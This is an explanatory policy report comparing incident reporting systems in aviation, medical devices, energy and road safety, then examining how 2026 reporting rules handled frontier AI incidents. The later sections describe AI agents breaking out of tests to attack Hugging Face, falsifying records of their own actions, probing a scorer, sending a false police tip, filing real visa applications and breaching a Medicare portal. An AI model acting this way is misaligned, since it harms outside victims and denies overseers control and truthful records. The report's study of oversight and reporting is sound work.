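The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing. If the control tower tells the FAA about the hold line, the pilot can produce the strip and avoid a fine or suspension if the case meets the programme's conditions. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, reports that some pilots had filed for both themselves and their first officer, but the strip protects only the person named on it. If someone reports an accident or a crime, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the name attached.

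People trust this arrangement enough to use it heavily. The programme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, puts the total at over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 now arriving in a typical month. In the worked example, ASRS mainly raises the share of errors that people report, especially near misses that nobody else would have known about.

It does much less to help anyone trace an error to AI. Pilots can mention AI in the written account, but only if they know it was there. A pilot using Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, for instance, would see only a number on a display. If the number was poor, the pilot would probably blame the flight computer. The analysts could ask about it by telephone, but they do not investigate the equipment, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says the programme doesn't verify reports.

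Searching the database for "artificial intelligence" would therefore find reports that contain those words. It would miss the report from the pilot with the odd altitude and might include one from a pilot who complained about a chatbot's weather summary. The results also couldn't be used to calculate a rate, because filing is voluntary and the database does not include every report NASA receives.

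Aviation has other channels that depend less on what a pilot notices. Many airlines routinely download flight data and search it for events such as overly steep descents. Airlines must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, including flight control failures. An investigator with the flight recorders and the manufacturer's documents is much more likely to find a fault in a neural network than an analyst with a one-page account. But investigators examine only a few events closely, and those would not include a poor altitude recommendation that the pilot ignored.

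### A manufacturer's report to the FDA

Medical device reporting relies more on legal duties than on trust. When a hospital learns that a device may have contributed to a death, it has ten working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. It normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning of a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, or within five working days for certain urgent dangers. Doctors and patients may also report, but more than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

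Each report combines a written account with codes from an international list. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) explains the codes with worked examples. In one, AI software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays misses the disease in a 73-year-old patient with a chronic lung condition, who ends up in intensive care. The investigation finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the problem began with an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

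| What the code describes | Code chosen | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The problem someone observed | False negative result | No |
| The part of the device involved | Computer software | No |
| What the investigation found | AI training or validation problem | Yes |
| The root cause | AI training or validation process | Yes |

This order makes sense because the first code should record what somebody saw, and a doctor can see a missed pneumonia but not a gap in the training data. But as a result, the codes mention AI only if the manufacturer investigates and concludes that the AI was at fault. In the worked case, the manufacturer needed its own device data and information from the hospital to reach that conclusion. A manufacturer that knows only the device's name can still file a fully coded report by choosing codes such as "insufficient information" and "conclusion not yet available".

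American reports use the same scheme, because FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* matches every FDA code to one of the forum's. The forum's 2026 update revised 43 of the terms for observed problems and added none, according to its release notes (IMDRF, 2026).

Counts of those terms reveal little about AI. openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 161,618 uses of "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" and 9,388 uses of "Computer Software Problem" between May and September 2026. Some of these reports may involve AI, but none of the most common terms refers to it, so an AI tool that missed a pneumonia would be hard to tell apart from a glucose meter that needed calibrating.

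### Counting reports by device instead

Researchers can start with a list of AI products instead of relying on the codes. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE for the names and makers of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They also searched safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

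Only 52 of the 903 devices (about 6%) had any report in MAUDE. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, typically a little over a year after authorisation. About half of the recalled devices (22) had no matching report or safety notice in either source, so someone watching the public records would have had no warning.

That result does not prove that manufacturers hid anything. A company may find a fault in its own tests and recall the product before anyone is hurt, which is how the system should work. Matching by name can also miss reports, since people spell product names differently. Some devices may have had no reports because few hospitals used them.

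A recall of an AI device may also have nothing to do with its AI. Of the 43 recalls, 29 involved products that combine software with hardware, and the reported problems included electrical and mechanical faults. The most common reported problem was how people used the devices, which affected 12 of those recalled. If a radiologist trusts a tool on a type of scan it was never meant to read, the manufacturer may record a use problem without mentioning the AI.

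### What is missing from the device reports

Even a perfect set of AI codes would depend on manufacturers filling them in. A study published in *The BMJ* in November 2026 examined summary reports, in which a manufacturer groups many events together instead of reporting each one. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes the results:

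- 57% of the summary reports described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem";
- 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem;
- 11% wrongly indicated that they contained only one event, which left nearly 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

The article's subheading rounds the last figure to "at least 12,000". That figure covers only events in reports that manufacturers filed, so it excludes unreported events. It is also small compared with the about 4.4 million reports the database received between September 2019 and December 2022. The blanks matter more for AI than the miscount because researchers who know about the miscounted events can correct the total, but they can't learn what failed from a report with no identified problem.

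The study covers devices of every kind, and it is unclear how many of the summaries concerned AI. The question still matters for AI because 552 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for a programme that lets manufacturers group certain malfunctions.

Summary reporting has a poor history. In *Hidden Harm*, KFF Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to an FDA database the public could not see. The FDA announced the end of that programme in 2019 but, according to Kenner, kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public.

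Many individual reports arrive late. An earlier *BMJ* study, summarised in HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, found that manufacturers filed 71% of reports within 30 days of learning of the event and 9.1%, or over 400,000, after more than six months. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* adds that 22.4% of reports on the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky. Delays matter more for AI models than for hip implants because the models change much faster.

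MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of two ways to treat high blood pressure, notes that researchers therefore cannot calculate rates or compare products. The 1,357 authorisations that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted do not show usage either, since one product might read ten scans a week and another ten thousand.

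### Reports that stay inside the hospital

Before a manufacturer can report a problem, someone at the hospital usually has to notice and record it. Hospitals have internal systems for this, but staff often don't use them. CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* cites a 2012 federal report in which these systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients. The reviewers went through the records of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and checked which harms had an internal report. Hospital managers said staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable. The other 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

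Those figures are old and not about AI, but the reasons for underreporting probably still apply. When harmful events went unreported, it was mostly because the people who saw them did not think of them as incidents. If an AI note-taker leaves out a symptom, the error seems even less likely to be seen as an incident, because the doctor may correct the note and move on.

If a doctor reports an AI error, the report may stay within the hospital. Developers of chatbots and other software outside the FDA's device rules do not have to report anything to the agency. Federal law lets hospitals share safety reports confidentially with approved organisations that look for patterns, but joining is voluntary and the raw reports stay private. As a result, the public has the least information about the generative tools that hospitals have adopted fastest.

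### Disturbances on the grid and events at nuclear plants

American power companies report serious disturbances to the Department of Energy on Form OE-417. They must report the most serious events within one hour, such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or more, and some others within six hours, such as a blackout that affects more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. NERC, the grid standards body, collects separate reports, for example when a control room can't monitor or control its part of the grid for half an hour. It also encourages companies to analyse what went wrong, and publishes the lessons without naming the companies.

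These rules reliably capture large blackouts, which people would notice anyway, but they capture few AI errors that don't cause a blackout. If a model underestimates the evening's demand by 2,000 megawatts, operators start reserve power stations and customers pay slightly more, but operators don't have to file a report because nobody loses power.

If an AI error caused a blackout, the company could describe it in the written part of the form, but the form's list of causes has no separate entry for AI. The list includes weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator action. If an operator followed a model's bad advice about which line to switch off, the company would probably list the cause as "operator action". That would be accurate, but it would leave out the model's advice, which is what other companies would most need to know about.

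Nuclear plants have stronger rules for tracing causes. Under long-standing regulations, the operator must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and must usually send a written report within 60 days. The commission publishes the report, which must include the cause of each equipment failure or human error, similar past events, and the plant's plan to prevent a recurrence. Staff at each plant also record much smaller problems in an internal programme, often thousands a year, and the plant must find the causes of the significant ones.

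If AI contributed to a reportable event at a nuclear plant, investigators would have a good chance of finding out. So far there may be little to find, since plants mostly use AI to search documents. If a search tool returned an out-of-date procedure, the error might appear only in the plant's internal records, perhaps as a mistake by the engineer who trusted the tool.

American water companies have no national system for reporting near misses. They must warn customers within 24 hours about contamination that could quickly make people ill, but the rule covers the contamination, not any software failure that allowed it.

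### Crash reports that name the technology

Road safety regulators found a simple way to avoid most of the difficulty of tracing a crash to software. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company only has to establish whether the system was on, which the car's computer has usually recorded. It does not have to decide whether the software caused the crash, which could take months and which it has a strong incentive to deny.

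NHTSA can then look for patterns across crashes. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. If the reports had not named the system, NHTSA could not have picked out these four crashes from the millions that happen on American roads each year.

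The first year's figures also show how better detection can make a company look worse. Between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas some other makers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. Tesla also had many cars with these features on the road. NHTSA did not collect the distance driven with each system on, so nobody could tell from these figures whether Tesla's system was more dangerous. Crash rates are easier to calculate for driverless taxis because Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its mileage.

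Mandatory reports can still be incomplete or late. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The taxi had recorded video, so regulators could check the company's account against it. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. That June the agency had relaxed its reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

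The method transfers best to AI that somebody switches on for a specific task. A hospital can tell whether software had read a scan before the doctor did, but it would find it harder to tell whether a doctor had consulted a chatbot on a phone that morning.

### What journalists and volunteers catch

The AI Incident Database, by contrast, lets anyone submit a case. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Human editors approve each report and link it to an incident, and most reports are news stories. The version studied in the paper had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or between four and five reports per incident on average.

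*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed incident numbers up to 1,697 by September 2026. One of the newest entries was about an Australian patient whose AI medical scribe had falsely recorded that she used illegal drugs. The entry mentions no device regulator and came from a news report about the patient, who was upset enough to talk to a journalist. The database can therefore reveal errors that official systems have no duty to collect. Every entry also identifies AI as involved, because the database only includes AI incidents.

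Its weakness is that it contains what journalists find interesting. Of five recent entries on the front page that month, two were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track partners or rivals. The officers misused their access, and the technology may have worked correctly. One of the two entries came from a news story published in 2022, so an entry's date shows when an editor added it, not when the harm happened. A count of entries per year would therefore partly measure how active the volunteers were.

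Some kinds of failure rarely reach the press. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched this database and several similar ones in December 2024 and found that multiple automated share-trading incidents described by news outlets or regulators were missing. Financial firms report such events to regulators in confidence, partly to avoid alarming the markets. Near misses at airlines and faults at power stations are likely to be missing for similar reasons. So the database is good evidence that a type of failure happens, but not of how often it happens or which sector has the most cases.

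### What makes a report informative

| System | Noticing an error | Tracing it to AI | Getting it reported | Count of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Depends on the crew | Only if the reporter mentions AI | Strong protection, no duty | None |
| FDA device reports | Depends mostly on hospitals and patients | Codes exist, but only for investigation results | Legal duty, often late or incomplete | None |
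| Hospitals' internal reports | Staff miss or dismiss many events | Depends on the hospital | Some legal confidentiality | None |
| Grid disturbance reports | Strong for blackouts, weak for near misses | Only in the written account | Legal duty | None |
| Nuclear event reports | Strong: alarms, tests and internal records | Strong: the operator must explain the cause | Legal duty | None |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | Strong where cars send data | Strong: the system only has to be on | Legal duty, with fines | Mileage from some companies |
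| AI Incident Database | Depends on the press | Required for entry | Voluntary | None |

Recognition is the easiest of these to improve. Every form could include a question about whether AI was in use for the task, with "don't know" as a possible answer, followed by fields for the product and version. Reporters could then record the use of AI without having to blame it, which is the best feature of the crash reports. The question has to be about the task rather than the organization, because nearly every hospital and airline will soon be using AI for something. Many "don't know" answers would also be useful, as a sign that deployers do not know what software they run.

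A legal duty to report works best for harm that is hard to hide and for companies that regulators can fine. For near misses, the people who report them need protection instead, because the only witness is often the person who made the mistake. Aviation handles the two separately, with accidents reported to the NTSB and near misses to NASA. Hospitals could set up a similar separate channel for AI errors that a nurse or doctor caught in time.

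Dividing the number of reported errors by total use gives only the rate of reported errors. To estimate the real number, someone has to check a sample of the AI's work, much as the federal reviewers did with hospital records. Suppose the AI in the worked example handled 50,000 scans in the year, and reviewers check 500 of them at random and find ten dangerous errors. That 2% error rate implies about 1,000 errors in all, of which staff reported 33, or roughly one in 30. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800, but even if it were 500, staff would have reported fewer than one error in ten.

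## How reporting rules for frontier developers performed in 2026

In 2026, frontier developers had to report serious incidents under both EU and American law for the first time. That year, their agents broke into several companies' computers and an Australian government website. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that none of these break-ins clearly met the threshold for a compulsory report under American state law. The public learned about them from the companies involved, their victims and outside researchers.

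### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53, in force since January, sets a high threshold for reporting. Most of what it classes as "critical safety incidents" involves death, injury or catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315 use essentially the same definition but give developers less time to report. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

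The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

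No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026, the federal standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
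| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Federal practices | Voluntary | Control incident or near miss | None that binds |

The federal practices classify incidents by what the agent did, while the state laws classify them mostly by the resulting harm. A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the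 agent to take the action. If an agent obeys instructions that a hacker hid in a web page, the event is mainly a cybersecurity incident.

A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach the internet during a test and fail only because an engineer happened to have disconnected the machine.

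The practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. In the last stage, a company coordinates with the people affected, notifies the government and shares information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the guidance also recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Nuclear operators must do much of this by law, but it is voluntary for frontier developers.

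California deliberately chose a less detailed approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Incident reports are part of that evidence, so the approach fails if too few arrive. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

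### The Hugging Face breach under each set of rules

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it.

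State officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four categories do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and there was no catastrophe. The fourth, which covers certain kinds of deception by a model, is more arguable. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but that exemption probably would not apply because this test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking skill. However, the law also requires a link to catastrophic risk, which is hard to show because METR found only small-scale trials of the technique.

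METR published its findings on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. A developer with 15 days to report may therefore have to decide whether an incident qualifies before it has the facts to do so. The American crash-reporting rule for automated cars avoids this problem by making reporting depend only on whether the system was on. A rule for frontier developers could similarly depend on whether an agent had gained access to a computer outside the test.

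New York's law would have given the same result, because a 72-hour deadline makes no difference to an incident that nobody has to report.

The EU's rules did produce a report, from OpenAI to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to make one. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires death, serious injury or another listed harm, and arguably none of these occurred. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. It is also unclear whether the Act covered the model that most of the agents used. Its duties apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, and METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

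The AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient and chose to open an investigation, although the EU does not require an independent external investigation after an incident. The office neither built nor ran the models, but it can fine OpenAI, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot fine airlines. OpenAI's staff therefore have more reason to be guarded with the AI Office than a pilot has with crash investigators.

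The breach would almost certainly count as a control incident under the federal practices, which did not exist in July. This would be true even if many of the agents were following assignments from other agents, because the definition refers to instructions from the operator or an attacker, and another agent in the same test is neither.

The breach reopened the argument over California's law, SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but wanted a stronger version by late August. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have given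 developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The breach would have been more likely to qualify under that bill than under SB 53, though officials would still have had to connect it to a risk of mass casualties or very large losses.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read messages the agents had sent each other, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

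METR's most useful finding was about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported that they did it to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. The test's designers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited as specified, and an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible for this reason. A developer that thought the motive was theft might guard the answers better, but METR's account suggests that it should also check that its tests can be passed.

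METR also showed that the records need checking. It estimates that agents falsified at least one entry in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, but it can't rule out more successful tampering, partly because agents gained control of some of OpenAI's systems before the company copied the messages. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, normally assume that a flight recorder does not falsify its own data.

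Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but is not confident it would have noticed.

OpenAI set the terms of METR's review, including the period it could examine. That period ended on 13 July, so it excluded the following week, when agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's internal inquiry and planned fixes were also out of scope. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth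 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave METR more access when asked. METR at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which METR already had. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the broader set on the first day.

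METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its judgement in drafting. It was conscious that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders next time. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies refuse.

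METR could not establish whether OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour, or whether the planned fixes would prevent a repeat. In July it had said that investigating root causes would require, among other things, running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI were more like the early fact-finding after an air crash than the full investigation that leads to a final report.

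### Event, detection and notice

Legal deadlines normally start when a developer discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. In July a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

Suppose the model sent the tip on 15 July, Anthropic found it on 25 September and the police heard on 5 October. These dates are invented but fit the known months. The police would have waited 82 days, 72 of them before anyone at Anthropic knew. A 15-day reporting deadline would not have shortened the wait, and a 72-hour deadline would have shortened it by a week. Detecting the tip in half the time would have saved 36 days. Better monitoring would therefore have helped the police much more than a stricter deadline.

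| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From 8 July | At least a week later | Hugging Face found it first; OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Police in early October |
| Medicare portal breach (OpenAI) | June | About a month before it told the government | Government in September |

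None of the state laws would have required a report about the false tip, because it caused none of the listed harms. Even a required report would normally have gone to a state agency, not to the police officers reading the tip. The federal practices treat coordinating with affected parties and notifying government as separate steps. That separation makes sense because the police needed to know quickly that the tip was false, while a regulator would want to know why monitoring missed it for two months.

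The government had already become impatient. Another of Anthropic's models had been practising on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete applications in May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, which they can do only once they have noticed them, and it assigned a senior defence official to design a process.

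### When an agent reaches a public health system

Hospital procedures don't anticipate breaches like the one in Australia, where in June one of OpenAI's frontier agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that the government was not told until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox.

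Medicare neither developed nor deployed this agent. Pre-use approval and local validation protect an organisation from AI it chooses to use, so they could not have helped here. A hospital that uses no AI could suffer the same kind of breach. It would have to rely on its existing defences against human hackers, and on the developer to contain the agent and give prompt warning.

The email to a public inbox also resembles the 1974 case in which an airline crew's warning did not reach other airlines. OpenAI should have found a better address, but governments could make this easier by publishing a contact for such warnings. The federal practices call for developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, and government departments need similar channels. How companies divide responsibility is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises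 a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users as a question for future work.

OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Nuclear operators avoid this delay by telephoning first and sending a written report later. A developer could do the same, as long as the regulator didn't punish it for honest mistakes in the first call.

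### What developers disclosed by choice

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a framework for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, made up data, looked for login details without permission and put files on the public internet. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June.

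Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, usually because they involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

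OpenAI's framework goes further than the law in several ways. It covers incidents in training and testing, does not require that harm occurred, and favours disclosure when a case's importance is uncertain. OpenAI's alignment research lead, Kai Chen, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard. But the most serious cases, such as another Hugging Face breach, would probably go on the track without a deadline. OpenAI also decides which incidents count, can delay details for legal or security reasons, and can drop the framework at any time.

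Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies have since signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

One disclosure can also prompt others. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on an article at CircleID, a website about internet policy, wrote that Anthropic began searching its own logs only after OpenAI's announcement in July. This is one reader's account, but it fits the dates of the police tip, which Anthropic found some weeks later. Flores also describes an escape by one of Alibaba's agents, which the company's cloud firewall caught. The team first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, then traced it to their own agent by matching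 the firewall's timestamps to the training records. Alibaba reported the escape as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the press overlooked it for months.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to state and EU rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
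3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

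The first two would have brought in nearly every incident described here, but they are also the most likely to overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The known numbers are small, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May documented 44 incidents at four large developers, in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. NASA handles far more aviation reports than that every month. The true number of AI cases must be higher than 44 and will grow as companies run more agents, so a regulator would still need to pick out the serious ones. It could ask for a short notice of each near miss and require a full account only of those that involved outsiders, deception or a failed safeguard.

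Hugging Face's experience explains the recommendation on attribution. The company could see that it was under attack, but it went to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If an agent carried a reliable identifier, the victim could call the right company the same day. But an agent that is already evading controls might remove its identifier, so developers would also need to keep their own records to match against a victim's logs.

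METR's difficulties support the rule on preserving data. Many of its transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI said it could not recover the exact time of every action with the time and computing power available. In aviation, the law specifies what a flight recorder must store. Frontier developers could fairly object to storing everything, since agents produce enormous records and some contain customers' private data. A rule could require them to keep only records from tests of dangerous abilities and from agents with access to the internet or important internal systems.

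Independent investigation would be the hardest recommendation to carry out, because no public body has the staff. METR managed with three people, but only by relying on AI analysts it did not fully trust. The last recommendation is much easier to carry out. A regulator could publish each developer's list of promised fixes and the date someone checked them.

### An exchange without a NASA

The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, where companies would share failures and defences. A working group of an industry alliance drafted the proposal within about a week of the alliance forming, and it deals mainly with security incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a similar, existing private agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to tell each other about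 flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new abilities. It found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, makes the main criticism of SAFE in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina once misheard an air traffic controller, flew through a corner of restricted airspace and reported it to NASA's system. Reporting felt safe because NASA is a public body that cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the result. SAFE's members would run it without such a body, and governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers".

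Accascina also worries about who learns from the reports. Anyone can read NASA's database and newsletter, but SAFE might publish only some of its findings. If companies decide what is safe to publish, they may confuse danger to the public with damage to their reputation. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone else can review. Public lessons matter most to small companies and independent programmers who build on open-weight models, because they would not be members of SAFE.

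Accascina suggests that bodies such as the OECD and the UN help define incident categories and distribute lessons, without seeing confidential reports. This would make SAFE more legitimate, but companies would still hold the reports, whereas in aviation NASA holds them as an independent body. In the United States, the nearest candidate for that role is probably NIST, a public agency that sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. The October practices already include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST. But they also invite reports to the NSA, and a company or its foreign customers may hesitate to send an intelligence agency a detailed account of what went wrong.

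Flores's more basic objection to SAFE was that pilots file reports because filing can spare them a penalty, which SAFE can't offer. Outsiders also can't see an AI agent go astray the way air traffic controllers can see a plane leave its course. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record, which doesn't exist now. That is a reasonable argument for building SAFE, but it gives little reason to expect companies to report their worst failures.

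### Protecting candour without excusing harm

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same document. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI had published its own technical report and let METR publish another. Lawyers at other developers may now advise them to write less in their incident reports.

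Before this year's incidents, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had suggested shielding developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. The deposit is attractive because it gives a company a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing case.

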